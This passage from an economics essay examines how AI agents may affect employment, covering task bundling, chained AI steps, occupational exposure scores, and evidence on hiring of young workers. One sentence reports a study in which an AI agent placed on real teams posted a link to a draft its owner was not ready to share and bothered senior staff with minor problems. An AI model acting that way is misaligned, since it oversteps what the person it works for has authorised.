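Imas, in *How Will AI-driven Automation Actually Affect Jobs?*, sets out the formulas, which we can apply to a job with five equal tasks. An agent takes over three of them, so the worker has 2.5 times as long for each of the other two. If quality rises in proportion to time, output changes by the factor:

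*θ*³ × 2.5²

Here *θ* is the quality of the agent's work relative to the worker's earlier work. If the agent is as good as the worker was (*θ* = 1), output rises to 6.25 times its earlier level. Output rises even if the agent's work is only 55 per cent as good. The worker becomes more valuable to the firm, so the wage may rise too.

This argument is weakest in assuming that quality rises in proportion to the time spent. A lawyer who no longer has to review documents might devise a much better strategy, but a payroll clerk who spends 2.5 times as long asking a supervisor to confirm some hours will get the same answer. The clerk's freed time is useful only if there are more payrolls to process, so the result again depends on demand.

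Gans and Goldfarb conclude that common measures of exposure overstate displacement when tasks depend on one another in this way, because these measures just add up the tasks AI can do. The same objection applies to treating a benchmark score as the share of jobs at risk.

Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, has made an optimistic version of the argument. According to Fortune (2026), he spent most of 2025 warning that AI could eliminate half of entry-level white-collar work, but in May 2026 he invoked the Jevons paradox. He suggested that if AI does 90 per cent of a job, people will all do the remaining 10 per cent. Gans replies in *The Last Ten Per Cent* that this is only one possibility, and that lawyers might also end up with less work and firms with fewer lawyers.

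The kind of work that remains also affects pay. Gans describes research by the economists David Autor and Neil Thompson on how wages and employment change when software removes either the easiest or the hardest part of a job. If an accounting clerk no longer does routine bookkeeping, the remaining work is more demanding and fewer people qualify for it, so wages can rise while employment falls. If software removes the hardest part, more people can do the job, so employment can rise while wages fall. Higher pay in an occupation is therefore poor evidence that AI hasn't reduced employment there.

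### Bundles that are hard to split

An agent that can do a task on its own may still not be worth using, because separating the task from the rest of the job can cost too much. *Weak Bundle, Strong Bundle* (Garicano, Li and Wu, 2026) models this cost. In a weak bundle, the firm can cheaply give one task to AI and leave the person with a narrower job, which makes the person worse off if demand is inelastic enough. In a strong bundle, AI helps with a task, but the same person still has to provide the whole service.

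Travel agents are one of Luis Garicano's examples in Silicon Continent's *The task is not the job*. Their job was a weak bundle, because customers could book flights online without the agent's other services. Employment of travel agents is more than 60 per cent below its peak during the dot-com boom. Those who remain plan complicated or luxury trips, and average weekly earnings at travel agencies rose from 87 per cent of the private-sector average in 2000 to 99 per cent in 2025.

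Accounting is a stronger bundle of tasks than bookkeeping. A 2013 study put the probability of automating accountants' jobs at 94 per cent, but the US still has 1.6 million accountants and auditors. Official projections show their number growing by 5 per cent through 2034, while the number of bookkeeping and accounting clerks falls by 6 per cent. Garicano's explanation is that clerks mostly record and reconcile transactions, whereas accountants also interpret tax law for particular clients and take legal responsibility for audits.

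A job's tasks can be hard to split between AI and people for several reasons. A firm often can't tell in advance which tasks a customer will need. At a Chinese customer service company that has used its own AI model for two years, a manager told Garicano's coauthor Yanhui Wu that switching between AI and staff would cost too much. Doing one task can also make a person better at another. For example, talking to a patient can help a radiologist read the scan more accurately. And if AI drafts a document and a person signs it, it may be hard to establish who caused a mistake, so clients and regulators want one person to answer for the whole document.

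Managers' jobs also involve settling conflicts that nobody foresaw when writing the contracts. Garicano describes an electrician and a plumber who need to work on the same wall on the same day. Someone has to decide who waits, and people accept the decision more readily from a manager the firm can dismiss for getting it wrong. Garicano thinks AI could in principle acquire this authority, but only after society builds legal institutions for it.

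This theory explains past cases better than it predicts new ones. We know that travel agents had a weak bundle partly because so many of them lost their jobs. To forecast the effect of AI agents, economists would have to classify occupations as weak or strong bundles before they know the outcome. According to Markus' Academy's summary, *Luis Garicano on AI and Messy Jobs* (2026), Garicano acknowledged in a July talk that there is little good research on which bundles will survive.

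### Which steps can an agent do in a row?

The order of the tasks can matter as much as their number. *Chaining Tasks, Redefining Work* (Demirer, Horton and colleagues, 2026) models work as a fixed sequence of steps. A worker can do a step by hand or let AI do it and check the result. If AI does several steps in a row, which the paper calls a chain, the worker checks only the last one. For example, a data scientist might let AI find the data, run the analysis and write the report, then check only the report.

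A longer chain saves checks but is more likely to fail, because every step has to succeed. If the worker repeats the attempt until it works, the expected human time is:

time to check the last step ÷ (*q*₁ × *q*₂ × … × *q*ₙ)

Here each *q* is the AI's probability of success on one step. In an example from the paper, a workflow has two easy steps and two hard ones. If we read the paper's units of time as minutes, an easy step takes 8 minutes to do by hand and 6 to check, and a hard step takes 6 minutes to do by hand and 3.5 to check. The AI has a 70 per cent chance of success on each easy step and a 30 per cent chance on each hard one.

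| Order of the steps | Cheapest arrangement | Human time |
|---|---|---|
| Easy, hard, easy, hard | The worker does everything | 28 minutes |
| Easy, easy, hard, hard | AI does both easy steps | 24.2 minutes |

Using AI for a single easy step takes an average of 6 ÷ 0.7 = 8.6 minutes of checking, which is longer than doing the step by hand. Using it for two easy steps in a row takes an average of 6 ÷ (0.7 × 0.7) = 12.2 minutes, compared with 16 by hand. A benchmark that tested the four steps separately would give the AI a success rate of 50 per cent at both firms, although one firm would use it for half of the steps and the other for none.

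AI may also take over a step that it does badly, so a low score on one task doesn't guarantee that a person will keep doing it. In another of the paper's examples, AI succeeds 95 per cent of the time on the first step, 30 per cent on the second and 90 per cent on the third. On its own, the second step would take less human time by hand. But the whole sequence takes 35.4 minutes of human time if the worker does the first two steps and checks AI's work on the third, and 15.6 minutes if AI does all three and the worker checks only the end result.

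The three-step chain fails about three times in four, so this second result holds only if the worker can recognise a failure from the final output and if repeated attempts help. Repeated attempts don't always help, and some early mistakes are hard to see in the final output, like the wrong setting that spoiled GPT-6 Astra's experiment at Epoch AI.

Demirer and colleagues found patterns in actual AI use that fit their model. They combined O*NET tasks with ratings of exposure to AI and data on how people use Claude. They took the order of the steps from practitioners' descriptions of business processes and from sequences that a language model generated for each occupation. AI tended to do adjacent steps, and when similar steps appeared in different workflows, AI was more likely to do those whose neighbouring steps it also did. AI did a smaller share of the work when the exposed steps were scattered,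 even if there were just as many of them.

The data don't prove that chaining caused these patterns. People who use AI for one part of a workflow may be more willing to try it on the next. But the findings still give good reason to doubt forecasts that only count exposed tasks. Most office benchmarks also don't record which tasks follow one another in a job.

### What if agents can do the whole bundle?

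These reasons for a job to survive all depend on agents being unable to do some part of it, or on the cost of dividing the work between agents and people. If agents can do every task and coordinate the work themselves, people are no longer needed for the last 10 per cent. Silicon Continent quotes two forecasts of rapid automation to dispute them. Mustafa Suleyman, the chief executive of Microsoft AI, told the Financial Times that AI would fully automate most tasks of lawyers, accountants, project managers and marketing staff within 12 to 18 months. Amodei told Fox News that up to half of entry-level white-collar jobs could go within one to five years.

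Early gains for workers wouldn't refute these forecasts. In *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI* (2024), Anton Korinek and Donghyun Suh model an economy in which the share of automated tasks rises from zero to 100%. At first, workers get almost all the benefit. Then total wages peak and start to fall, although output keeps growing. Workers in a half-automated occupation could therefore see their pay rise for years before it collapsed.

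The jobs that remain could continue to pay well. *Automation, Savings, and Breakaway to a Post-Labour Economy* (2026) models an economy in which total labour income can collapse because so few jobs are left, while average pay in those jobs holds up or rises.

The effects may also come suddenly. Suppose a ten-step job takes an hour by hand, and checking the final result takes half an hour. For simplicity, suppose also that the firm gives the agent either all ten steps or none.

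| Success rate on each step | Success rate on all ten | Human time with the agent |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 35% | 86 minutes |
| 95% | 60% | 50 minutes |
| 99% | 90% | 33 minutes |

With a 90 per cent success rate on each step, the agent adds to the human time needed, but at 99 per cent it nearly halves that time. On a benchmark that tests the steps separately, this improvement would be only nine points. Demirer and colleagues likewise find that better AI may have little effect until it becomes worthwhile to give it a longer chain of steps, at which point firms reassign several steps at once.

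Firms also have more reason to automate the last task in a job than the first. Imas imagines that automating one task costs $10 million. Suppose a firm spends $12 million a year on 200 people in the job. If this is the only task they still do, automating it pays for itself in ten months. If it is one of 20 equally long tasks, automating it saves at most $600,000 a year and takes almost 17 years to pay off. A reader commented on the article that white-collar workers may therefore become more and more valuable and then suddenly lose that value. Imas is more worried about truck drivers and warehouse workers, whose jobs consist of only a few main tasks.

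A strong bundle protects a job less if firms can reorganize the work around agents. Gans's *Endogenous Task Bundling, Skills and Automation* predicts that automation will split a job if the machine has standard interfaces, so that another worker or system can easily take over from it. Markus' Academy reports that Garicano also sees unbundling as the real threat. If coordination becomes easy enough, AI will take more of the tasks and leave little of the old jobs. More people could then do what remains, which would push down pay.

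Some reorganization has already begun. In *The Organizational AI Gap*, Mollick (2026) reports hearing from executives that almost every company has a few teams of two or three people who have become ten to a hundred times more productive than they were a year ago. These teams reportedly finish projects that used to take dozens of people months. The figures are impressions from companies that have adopted AI aggressively, so they may be exaggerated. But even a much smaller gain would let a firm replace a department with a small team.

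### How fast can organizations change?

The computer scientists Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, expect AI to transform society, but at a pace set more by human and organizational change than by AI's capabilities. They criticise AI company leaders for assuming that superintelligence will remove obstacles, and others for treating existing professions and procedures as fixed. For example, AI may find new drugs faster, but they still have to go through years of clinical trials. Kapoor and colleagues think the next question is how to make the trials faster.

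Evidence from inside companies partly supports the view that an agent might do the tasks and the job remain. In *AI's anti-change agents*, Peck (2026) reports executives saying that most companies are spending heavily on AI tools but haven't worked out what to do next. Mollick's small teams have caused political infighting in their companies instead of raising productivity generally. Mollick also describes a study in which Google researchers placed an AI agent on more than 20 real teams for five months. The agent got a lot of work done, but it bothered senior people with minor problems and posted a link to a draft that its owner wasn't ready to show.

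Some of these obstacles could disappear quickly. A better model might learn whom to contact, and scores on simulated workdays have risen fast. Barres and colleagues note that agents can already coordinate in large groups, sometimes with few or no people involved. Other obstacles, such as licensing rules and legal liability, don't depend on the model. Kapoor and colleagues also expect capabilities to keep improving quickly, so higher benchmark scores alone can't settle their disagreement with Amodei and Suleyman.

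A paper from the Carnegie Endowment traces the wider debate about jobs to disagreement over when AI will complete many work tasks reliably and how strongly and quickly the economy will create new jobs. It places Amodei, Suleyman and Korinek among those who are alarmed, and Kapoor, Narayanan and Acemoglu among those who expect slower change. A slow transition would give the economy more time to create other work, even if agents eventually did every task in the old jobs.

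Competition could shorten that time. An established payroll company with 30 clerks may need years to rewrite its procedures and agree on who approves what. A new company could start with three people and design its procedures around agents. If it charged much less and made no more mistakes than the older company, customers could switch to it before the older company had finished reorganizing. The clerks would lose their jobs even though their employer had never learned to use agents.

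## Do the occupations where AI scores well lose work first?

If agents replace payroll clerks, national statistics should show fewer payroll clerks, whether the clerks' own employer or a competitor adopted the agents. Economists can therefore test whether AI affects occupations in the predicted order without knowing what happens inside any firm. They score each occupation by how well AI can do its work, then check whether employment fell more in high-scoring occupations.

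The prediction has been partly right. Workers in high-scoring occupations use AI more, and these occupations now employ fewer young people than we would otherwise expect. But their total employment has not clearly fallen, and many were already growing slowly before ChatGPT existed. The scores in these studies also rarely come from tests of agents.

### How an occupation gets its score

Felten, Raj and Seamans (2018) measure AI's progress in areas such as image recognition, rate how closely each area relates to human abilities such as written comprehension, and weight each ability by its importance in an occupation. Tolan, Pesole and colleagues (2021) link 59 kinds of task to 14 cognitive abilities, and those abilities to 328 AI benchmarks. Their score reflects how much research went into each benchmark rather than how well AI performed on it.

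Both methods assume that an AI system that does well on a reading test can do the reading in any job. That assumption is risky, because the agents described earlier could write software but couldn't close a pop-up window.

The most widely used scores come from rating tasks. In *GPTs are GPTs*, Eloundou, Manning and colleagues (2024) had people and GPT-4 judge whether a language model could halve the time each O\*NET task takes without lowering the quality. In their main measure, a task scores 1 if the model can do this alone, 0.5 if it needs additional software, and 0 otherwise. If a payroll clerk had five equally important tasks, with two scoring 1, two scoring 0.5 and one scoring 0, the occupation's exposure score would be the average, 0.6.

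These ratings don't distinguish tasks that AI takes over from tasks it only speeds up, and they describe the AI of early 2023. *AI Exposure Scores* (Lund, Euyang and colleagues, 2026) shows that policy studies still rely on the ratings, often leaving out the limits that Eloundou and colleagues stated.

Researchers can also run models on tests written for each occupation. Wan and colleagues generated 50 tasks for each of 43 GDPval occupations for less than $1,000 in total. They roughly estimate that GDPval's own tasks cost at least $500,000. Scores on the generated tasks have an average rank correlation of 0.67 with GDPval scores. This figure appears to measure how similarly the two tests rank models within an occupation, not how similarly they rank occupations.

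The synthetic tests are poorly suited to ranking occupations because a model's score depends on how often a judge prefers its answers to those of o3-mini, an older OpenAI model. A high score in accounting means that the model beats o3-mini at accounting, not that AI does accounting better than law.

Wan and colleagues' separate exposure estimate does allow a comparison between occupations. It exceeds actual use of Claude in every broad occupational group, but it is low by the standards of the field. Under a rubric based on Eloundou and colleagues' method, AI could speed up at least half of the tasks in 69 per cent of occupations, compared with 47 per cent under Wan and colleagues' estimate. Their estimate is lower partly because it accounts for obstacles such as private data and proprietary software.

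### What happened to employment as AI improved

Dominski, Boes and Lee (2026), in *Advancing AI Capabilities and Evolving Labor Outcomes*, use a score that changes as AI improves. They distinguish four stages of AI: machine learning before ChatGPT, chatbots, reasoning models and agents. (An earlier version of the paper had five.) They split O\*NET's tasks into 99,157 subtasks. Preparing a tax return, for example, includes gathering the client's documents, calculating the taxable income and authorizing the return. Three language models then judged each subtask at each stage, and the researchers combined the answers into a score for the task:

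exposure = (*A* + *B* + 100 − *C*) ÷ 3

Here *A* is the percentage of working time AI could save, *B* the percentage of the task it could complete alone, and *C* the percentage on which people keep an advantage, for example because the law requires a person's authority. If *A* were 60, *B* 30 and *C* 40, the exposure would be 50. The average occupation's exposure rose from 12 at the first stage to 45 at the agent stage.

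The scores are language models' estimates of what AI can do, because nobody tested an agent on these subtasks. But across 141 occupations, the rise in exposure has a correlation of 0.71 with the share of workers who say they use generative AI. The older scores correlate about as strongly, at 0.73 for Eloundou and colleagues' measure and 0.70 for a 2023 version of the Felten measure. All three are therefore reasonable guides to which occupations use AI most.

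To see whether those occupations also lost work, Dominski and colleagues compared the first half of 2023 with the first half of 2026 in a monthly US survey of about 60,000 households. They adjusted for the age, education, sex, race and region of each occupation's workers. The table shows how much more each outcome changed in occupations whose exposure had risen by an extra 12 points, roughly the gap between the average office job and the average computing job. The 95 per cent intervals are calculated from the paper's standard errors.

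| Outcome | Difference per 12 points of exposure | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Number of workers | −1.9% | −4.6% to +1.0% |
| Unemployment rate | +0.16 percentage points | −0.08 to +0.40 |
| Weekly hours | +0.20 hours | +0.02 to +0.38 |
| Share working part-time | −0.74 percentage points | −1.23 to −0.25 |
| Number of workers under 30 | −7.9% | −11.3% to −4.3% |

Total employment may have fallen slightly in the more exposed occupations, but the data are also consistent with no fall. Average hours rose by 12 minutes a week, mostly because these occupations lost part-time workers. Only the number of young workers clearly fell.

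These estimates are far smaller than those in the paper's July 2025 version. According to Lund and colleagues, that version associated ten points of exposure with a fall in employment of 5.6 to 8.5 "percentage points" (presumably per cent, since employment is a number of workers) and 0.31 fewer hours a week. The new version associates ten points with a fall in employment of about 1.6 per cent and a rise in hours.

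The old estimate was implausibly large. The most and least exposed quarters of occupations differ by about 31 points on the new scale. If the old scale was similar, the most exposed quarter would have lost 17 to 26 per cent of its workers relative to the least exposed quarter in two years. The new data show a gap of about 5 per cent over three years, which could be due to chance. The scores, method and period all changed between versions, so we can't tell which change mattered most. But citing the 2025 figures as evidence that exposure predicts job losses means relying on a result that the researchers have replaced.

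The new estimates are more plausible. People under 30 make up about a quarter of the workforce in these occupations, so a fall of 8 per cent among them would reduce total employment by 2 per cent, which is very close to the estimate for all workers. The unadjusted data show a smaller gap in the same direction, of about 12 per cent. The number of young workers fell by about 9 per cent in the most exposed quarter of occupations and rose by 3 per cent in the least exposed. The adjusted estimate implies a gap of about 19 per cent, so part of that gap depends on the comparison with occupations that employ similar people.

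### The most exposed occupations did not lose the most

Exposure did not exactly predict where young people lost the most ground. It rose most in computing, by 53 points, compared with 41 points in office and administrative support. But when Dominski and colleagues broke down their estimate for young workers by occupation, office support accounted for 42 per cent of it and computing for only 2 per cent. Customer service representatives alone accounted for about a quarter.

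About two fifths of the estimate comes from occupations such as nursing, where exposure rose little and the number of young workers held up, rather than from losses in exposed occupations. An ageing population needs more nurses whatever AI can do, and this would make exposed occupations look worse by comparison.

When the researchers compared occupations only with others in the same broad group, the fall among young workers was slightly larger, at about 9 per cent, so the result isn't only a contrast between offices and hospitals. The fall was also similar when they replaced their scores with those of Eloundou or Felten, both of which predate most of the employment changes. This rules out the possibility that the language models rated occupations as exposed simply because they had learned which ones were shrinking.

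The estimate is less stable over time. It was about 3 per cent for the three years to the end of 2025 and 8 per cent for the three years to the first quarter of 2026. Such a jump within one quarter could be either a sudden effect of agents or noise, because the survey interviews few young people in any one occupation. Accounting for how common remote work is in each occupation reduces the estimate by up to about half. Dominski and colleagues do not claim to have identified the effect of AI.

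### Were these occupations already in decline?

An exposure score can appear to predict job losses because it picks out occupations that were shrinking anyway. Gan (2026), in *Execution and Evaluation*, checked for this with US employment figures going back to 2012. Gan used Eloundou and colleagues' scores for 323 groups of white-collar occupations and adjusted for how routine the work was and what kind of tasks it involved. The table shows how much more slowly an occupation grew if its exposure was 0.25 higher on the 0-to-1 scale.

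| Period | Slower growth per year |
|---|---|
| 2016–2019 | 1.4% |
| 2019–2022 | 0.9% |
| 2022–2025 | 2.2% |

Exposed occupations were already growing more slowly than others in 2016–2019, when no firm could have replaced a clerk with a language model. After 2022 the gap was wider than in the pandemic years, but not significantly wider than in 2016–2019. A forecaster who ranked occupations by their earlier growth, without any AI test, would therefore have predicted much of the order in which they fell behind.

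Gan also distinguishes tasks that involve producing something (execution) from tasks that involve judging whether a result is right (evaluation). A payroll clerk executes by calculating wages and evaluates by checking a colleague's time sheets. Gan had a language model rate all 19,265 O\*NET tasks on a scale between execution and evaluation and, separately, on whether AI could do them to a professional standard. The third measure, actual AI use, comes from Anthropic's data on conversations with Claude.

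The three measures rank occupations differently. Among white-collar occupations, the correlation between AI's rated capability and Claude use is only 0.48. AI can handle similar amounts of underwriters' and programmers' work, but underwriters mostly evaluate and programmers mostly execute. If employers still want a person to be responsible for the final judgement, the same agent could threaten programmers' jobs more than underwriters', and a capability score alone would not show that difference.

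Changes in employment between 2022 and 2025 fit this idea but don't prove it. White-collar occupations with little execution and little Claude use grew by 6.9 per cent on average. Those with a lot of one but not the other grew by 3 to 4 per cent, and those with a lot of both shrank by 4.6 per cent. If the effects of execution and Claude use added up, the last group would have stayed about the same size. The extra loss of almost 5 per cent could be due to chance. The Claude data also begin in December 2024, well after the start of the period, so changes in employment may have influenced AI use instead of the reverse.

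Execution-heavy occupations have grown more slowly in every period since 2012, with no clear change when generative AI arrived. Most of this pattern comes from differences between broad families of occupations, such as office support and management. Within families, Gan found that neither execution nor AI capability significantly predicted employment growth from 2019 to 2025 among workers of all ages. Capability also did not predict slower growth across all occupations, including manual ones. Dominski and colleagues did find a difference within broad groups, but for young workers.

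### Different scores, different orders

Even if high-exposure occupations do lose work first, forecasters have to identify them. Moreira Tomei and Klein Teeselink (2026) report in *What Jobs Can AI Learn?* that when three recent language models applied Eloundou and colleagues' rubric, they agreed on only 57 to 73 per cent of the labels. Average exposure ranged from 0.14 to 0.51, depending on the model.

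This disagreement is mainly about the level of exposure, which matters less for the order of occupations. In Dominski and colleagues' study, some of the three models that rated the subtasks also gave higher ratings than others, but the correlations between their occupation scores were above 0.9. However, changing the question can also change the order.

Moreira Tomei and Klein Teeselink ask which tasks AI could learn through reinforcement learning. They rate each task on eight properties, such as whether a computer can check the result and whether developers can simulate the setting easily. Tasks that need a human body score zero. Payroll and timekeeping clerks rank third among 894 occupations, behind data entry keyers and proofreaders. Chief executives and musicians score high on Eloundou and colleagues' scale but low on this one, because success in these jobs is hard to define and their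 work settings are hard to simulate.

The two measures have a correlation of 0.91 over all tasks. Without physical tasks, it falls to 0.38, or to −0.10 using the version rated by people instead of the one rated by GPT-4. The measures therefore agree that AI can do more of a bookkeeper's work than a roofer's, but a forecast of white-collar automation depends on how office jobs rank against each other, and the measures agree much less about that.

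Mouchel, Bouquet and Sheffi (2026), in *Who Counts as Exposed?*, show how much depends on one choice, the credit a task gets if AI could halve its time only with software that doesn't exist yet. Eloundou and colleagues gave such tasks half credit. Mouchel and colleagues made a new index with seven open-weight models and adjusted it to match Claude use. They then counted the US workers in occupations with an exposure above 0.5:

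| Credit for tasks that need extra software | Eloundou's scores | New index | Rank correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 5.5 million | 8.6 million | 0.54 |
| Half | 36.2 million | 30.1 million | 0.92 |
| Full | 74.1 million | 45.0 million | 0.92 |

The number of exposed workers in Eloundou's scores varies more than thirteenfold depending on how much credit is given, although the judgements about the tasks stay the same. The two indices order occupations similarly with half credit or more, but often disagree with no credit. Even at half credit, some occupations score very differently. Court reporters fall from 0.96 in Eloundou's scores to 0.21 in the new index, while paralegals rise from 0.53 to 0.86.

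Data on actual use do not settle such disputes, because the users of one AI platform are not a representative sample of the workforce. Yin and Ogut (2026) report in *Who Uses AI?* that computing and mathematical occupations produce 32 per cent of consumer conversations with Claude and 52 per cent of business use, but account for only 3.4 per cent of US employment. They estimated the link between exposure and employment ten times, changing only the source of the conversations, and the estimates varied by a factor of 1.9. The sign reversed when they replaced Anthropic's consumer data with its business data, so whether exposure appeared to reduce or increase employment depended on which of the two they used.

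When Yin and Ogut reweighted the data to match the workforce, the estimate based on Claude shrank by 93 per cent and the one based on Microsoft's Copilot by 42 per cent. Studies that rank occupations by Claude use, including Gan's comparison of use and execution, may therefore partly measure who Anthropic's customers are.

No single exposure score seems to predict unemployment risk well. Lund and colleagues describe a 2025 study by Frank, Ahn and Moro, which compared a decade of these scores with unemployment risk. The scores were only weakly correlated with one another, and some pointed in opposite directions. A weighted combination of five scores did better, explaining about 30 per cent of the differences in risk between occupations. That is useful for finding groups of workers who may need help, but it leaves most of the variation unexplained.

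### Do test results predict anything about occupations?

In *The AI Skills Shift*, Jadhav and Danve (2026) gave four language models 263 short written tasks covering the 35 skills in O\*NET, such as mathematics and negotiation. To link the test scores to AI use, they also calculated, for each skill, whether occupations that need it more have more exposure in Anthropic's data. If AI spreads first to the work it does best, the skills with high test scores should matter most in the more exposed occupations.

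Across 35 skills, the correlation between test scores and AI use was slightly negative, at −0.20. If there were no relationship, a correlation at least this far from zero would still appear about a quarter of the time (*p* = 0.26), so the result is consistent with no relationship. The test is also weak because its scoring program rewarded long, structured answers, which led the models to score higher on hard tasks (61) than on easy ones (53). Mathematics scored highest, at 73, and reading comprehension second lowest, at 46, which may reflect the length of the answers more than how well the models read. The study therefore doesn't establish that test scores fail to predict where people use AI.

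Somerstep, Guha and colleagues (2026) address this section's question more directly in *The Open Source Economic Index of AI Adoption and Capability* because they tested an agent. They generated almost 5,000 workplace scenarios for nine occupations. The agent, which ran on the open-weight Chinese model Kimi K2.5, had to carry out each request with tools such as databases. It made about 60 per cent of the required tool calls correctly. It usually followed the right general procedure but got details wrong, and few attempts did well on every measure.

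Somerstep and colleagues then compared these results with public records of conversations with ChatGPT. In general, the share of scenarios in which the agent completed the whole workflow was larger than the share whose tasks appeared repeatedly in the conversations. Capability was therefore ahead of use, as in the study by Wan and colleagues. But the same model wrote the scenarios, simulated the tools, played the user and did the work, so the work may have been easier than it would be in a firm. The study also has no data on employment.

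None of the studies cited here uses agents' success rates on office tasks to predict employment in each occupation, which is the central gap in the evidence. Dominski and colleagues have employment data but only ratings of what AI could do. Somerstep and colleagues have an agent's results but no employment data. Wan and colleagues suggest relating their measures to employment and wages in future work.

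A forecaster relying on the original results from TheAgentCompany would have expected programmers to lose work before office staff, while one relying on the ratings that Mertens and colleagues collected would have expected the reverse. So far, the fall in the number of young workers fits the ratings better, but comparing only two occupational groups can't establish that the ratings are the better predictor.

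A proper test would need many more occupations. To be statistically significant, the correlation between success rates and employment growth would have to be at least 0.67 with the nine occupations that Somerstep and colleagues studied, but only about 0.30 with GDPval's 44. Each success rate would also have to be fairly precise. GDPval has 30 tasks per occupation, and if each were marked pass or fail, a score of 50 per cent could reflect a true rate anywhere between 33 and 67 per cent. Errors that large would make the ranking of occupations unreliable and could hide a real relationship.

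The researchers would have to publish their ranking before the employment figures came out, so that they could not pick whichever test fit the figures. They would also have to compare each occupation with its own earlier trend, because exposed occupations have grown slowly before. They would then have to wait, because the official US figures for detailed occupations pool three years of surveys. If firms suddenly stopped hiring payroll clerks, the full fall in employment would take years to appear.

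## What have hiring and employment done as agents improved?

Between December 2024 and September 2026, the best success rate on TheAgentCompany rose from 24 to 50.6 per cent. If better agents replace office workers, hiring should have weakened over the same period, especially in firms and jobs that can use them. Economists have looked for this in job advertisements, payroll records and surveys of managers. In several countries, fewer young people are getting jobs in occupations exposed to AI, but total employment has hardly changed.

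### Share prices and job advertisements

Most labour studies measure exposure to AI in general. Borri, Cheremukhin and colleagues (2026), in *The Rise of Agents and the Labor Market*, tried to isolate agents. No public register lists the firms that use agents, so they inferred each firm's exposure from its share price:

1. They measured agent use with data from OpenRouter, a service that passes requests to more than 400 AI models and handles about 2 per cent of the world's AI use. They counted the tokens (short pieces of text) in responses that end with the model calling a tool, for example to read a file.
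2. For each listed firm, they estimated over 26 weeks how its shares moved when agent use grew faster or slower:

   firm's weekly return = *α* + *β* × growth in agent use + *γ* × market return + error

The firm's exposure is *β*. The market term removes movements common to all shares. They then compared this exposure with the later growth in the firm's job postings.

Borri and colleagues studied 1,784 firms and 34.8 million US job postings. Firms whose exposure to AI agents was one standard deviation higher had 2.11 per cent lower growth in postings over the next six months (95 per cent interval, 0.7 to 3.5 per cent) and 3.20 per cent lower growth over nine months. Exposure to AI use in general did not significantly predict growth in postings once they took exposure to agents into account.

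They also studied the release of Claude Code 2.0, a new version of Anthropic's coding agent, on 29 September 2025. They used each firm's exposure from three days earlier, so that the market's reaction could not affect it. Before the release, posting growth did not differ significantly between more and less exposed firms. Over the following six months, posting growth was 4.73 per cent lower for each standard deviation of exposure (interval 1.6 to 7.8). Postings fell by about 6 per cent on average in the most exposed quarter of firms and rose by about 1 per cent in the least exposed quarter.

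The difference was 4.5 per cent for non-senior jobs and close to zero for senior ones. Entry-level jobs did not clearly do worse than the rest, because the gap between the estimates for junior titles (5.0 per cent) and all other postings (3.7 per cent) could easily be due to chance.

### What a share price can and can't show

A high *β* means that investors push a firm's shares up when agent use grows, so the "exposed" firms are largely those that investors expect to gain. A translation agency losing customers to agents could have a negative *β* and count as barely exposed, even while it lays off staff.

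The link between *β* and actual use of agents is also weak. On average, 5.5 per cent of firms mentioned AI agents in their official reports over a six-month period. A firm with exposure one standard deviation higher was 1.4 percentage points more likely to mention them.

Share prices and job postings both depend on how well investors and managers expect a firm to do. Borri and colleagues acknowledge this problem and use the Claude Code comparison to address it. But anything else that affected the same firms in autumn 2025 would look like an effect of agents.

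Some of the detailed results don't fit well with the idea that agents are taking over office work. After the release, the estimated difference was as large for production, transport and warehouse jobs (2.8 per cent) as for sales and office jobs (2.7 per cent). It was largest in the health industry, and small and insignificant in high technology, where we would expect firms to adopt a coding agent first. Agents can't do physical work such as moving pallets, although a firm that expects to need fewer people might hold back on all its hiring. But when Borri and colleagues used every month in their data instead of the release alone, the difference was larger for office jobs (1.6 per cent) than for production jobs (0.7 per cent).

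The monthly difference in postings fell from a peak of 7.6 per cent in January 2026 to 5.4 per cent in June, while agent use on OpenRouter grew from 9 to 120 trillion tokens a month. If agents were directly replacing recruits, the difference should have widened. The monthly estimates are imprecise, and exposures from September may have been out of date by June, so the data could have missed some widening.

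Even if the effect is real, it would not help much in forecasting a particular firm's job postings. Exposure to agents on its own accounted for only about 1 per cent of the variation in firms' posting growth in the six months after the release. The exposure ratings by Eloundou and colleagues did no better, as firms that recruit for highly rated occupations did not have significantly lower posting growth than similar firms that don't.

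### The 19 per cent gap

The best-known finding about AI and young workers comes from Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026), in *Canaries in the Coal Mine*. The Stanford economists used records from ADP, a US payroll company, on 3.5 to 5 million full-time employees a month. Between November 2022, when ChatGPT came out, and June 2026, the number of workers aged 22 to 25 fell by about 11 per cent in the most exposed two fifths of occupations and rose by about 10 per cent in the others. The gap is therefore:

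1 − 0.89 ÷ 1.10 = 19 per cent

Employment of these young workers is 19 per cent lower than if it had kept pace with that of their peers in less exposed jobs. About half of this gap comes from growth in the less exposed jobs rather than from a fall in the young workers' own employment. Experienced workers show no comparable gap. Across all ages, employment in the most exposed fifth of occupations grew by 4 per cent, compared with 6 per cent in the whole sample.

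The gap was already 15 per cent in July 2025. Three months later, the best agent completed 2.5 per cent of the projects in the Remote Labor Index. Most of the gap therefore opened before agents could finish much paid work on their own. Chatbots might explain it, since an experienced employee with a chatbot can do tasks that used to go to a junior, but causes unrelated to AI might also explain it.

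The gap comes from differences in hiring, not from firms dismissing young people. The rate at which young people in the most exposed occupations leave or lose their jobs has fallen since 2022, at least as much as it has for young people in the least exposed occupations.

Young people's employment fell mainly in occupations where people mostly have Claude do tasks for them, with no similar decline where they mostly use it to help with tasks. This is the study's best evidence that AI is responsible, because higher interest rates would not obviously reduce employment more in the first group. But it relies on how Claude's users behave, and Yin and Ogut showed that they are a poor sample of the workforce.

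### France, Canada and Denmark

In France, Bergeaud, Bertheau and colleagues also found a change in hiring but not in headcount, in *Generative AI*, a Banque de France post of October 2026. According to Le Monde Informatique's *IA générative*, permanent hires of people aged 21 to 29 fell by 28 per cent in the occupations most exposed to AI between November 2022 and March 2026, and by 7.5 per cent in the least exposed. But young people also left permanent jobs less often, with departures falling by 23 per cent in the most exposed occupations and 6 per cent in the least exposed.

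Suppose 100 young people used to join an exposed occupation each year and 100 used to leave. Now 72 join and 77 leave, so the occupation loses five people a year, rather than the 28 it would lose if only hiring had fallen. Firms may be hiring less because fewer people leave, or people may be staying because there are fewer openings elsewhere. Total employment did not differ significantly between firms that report using AI intensively and other firms.

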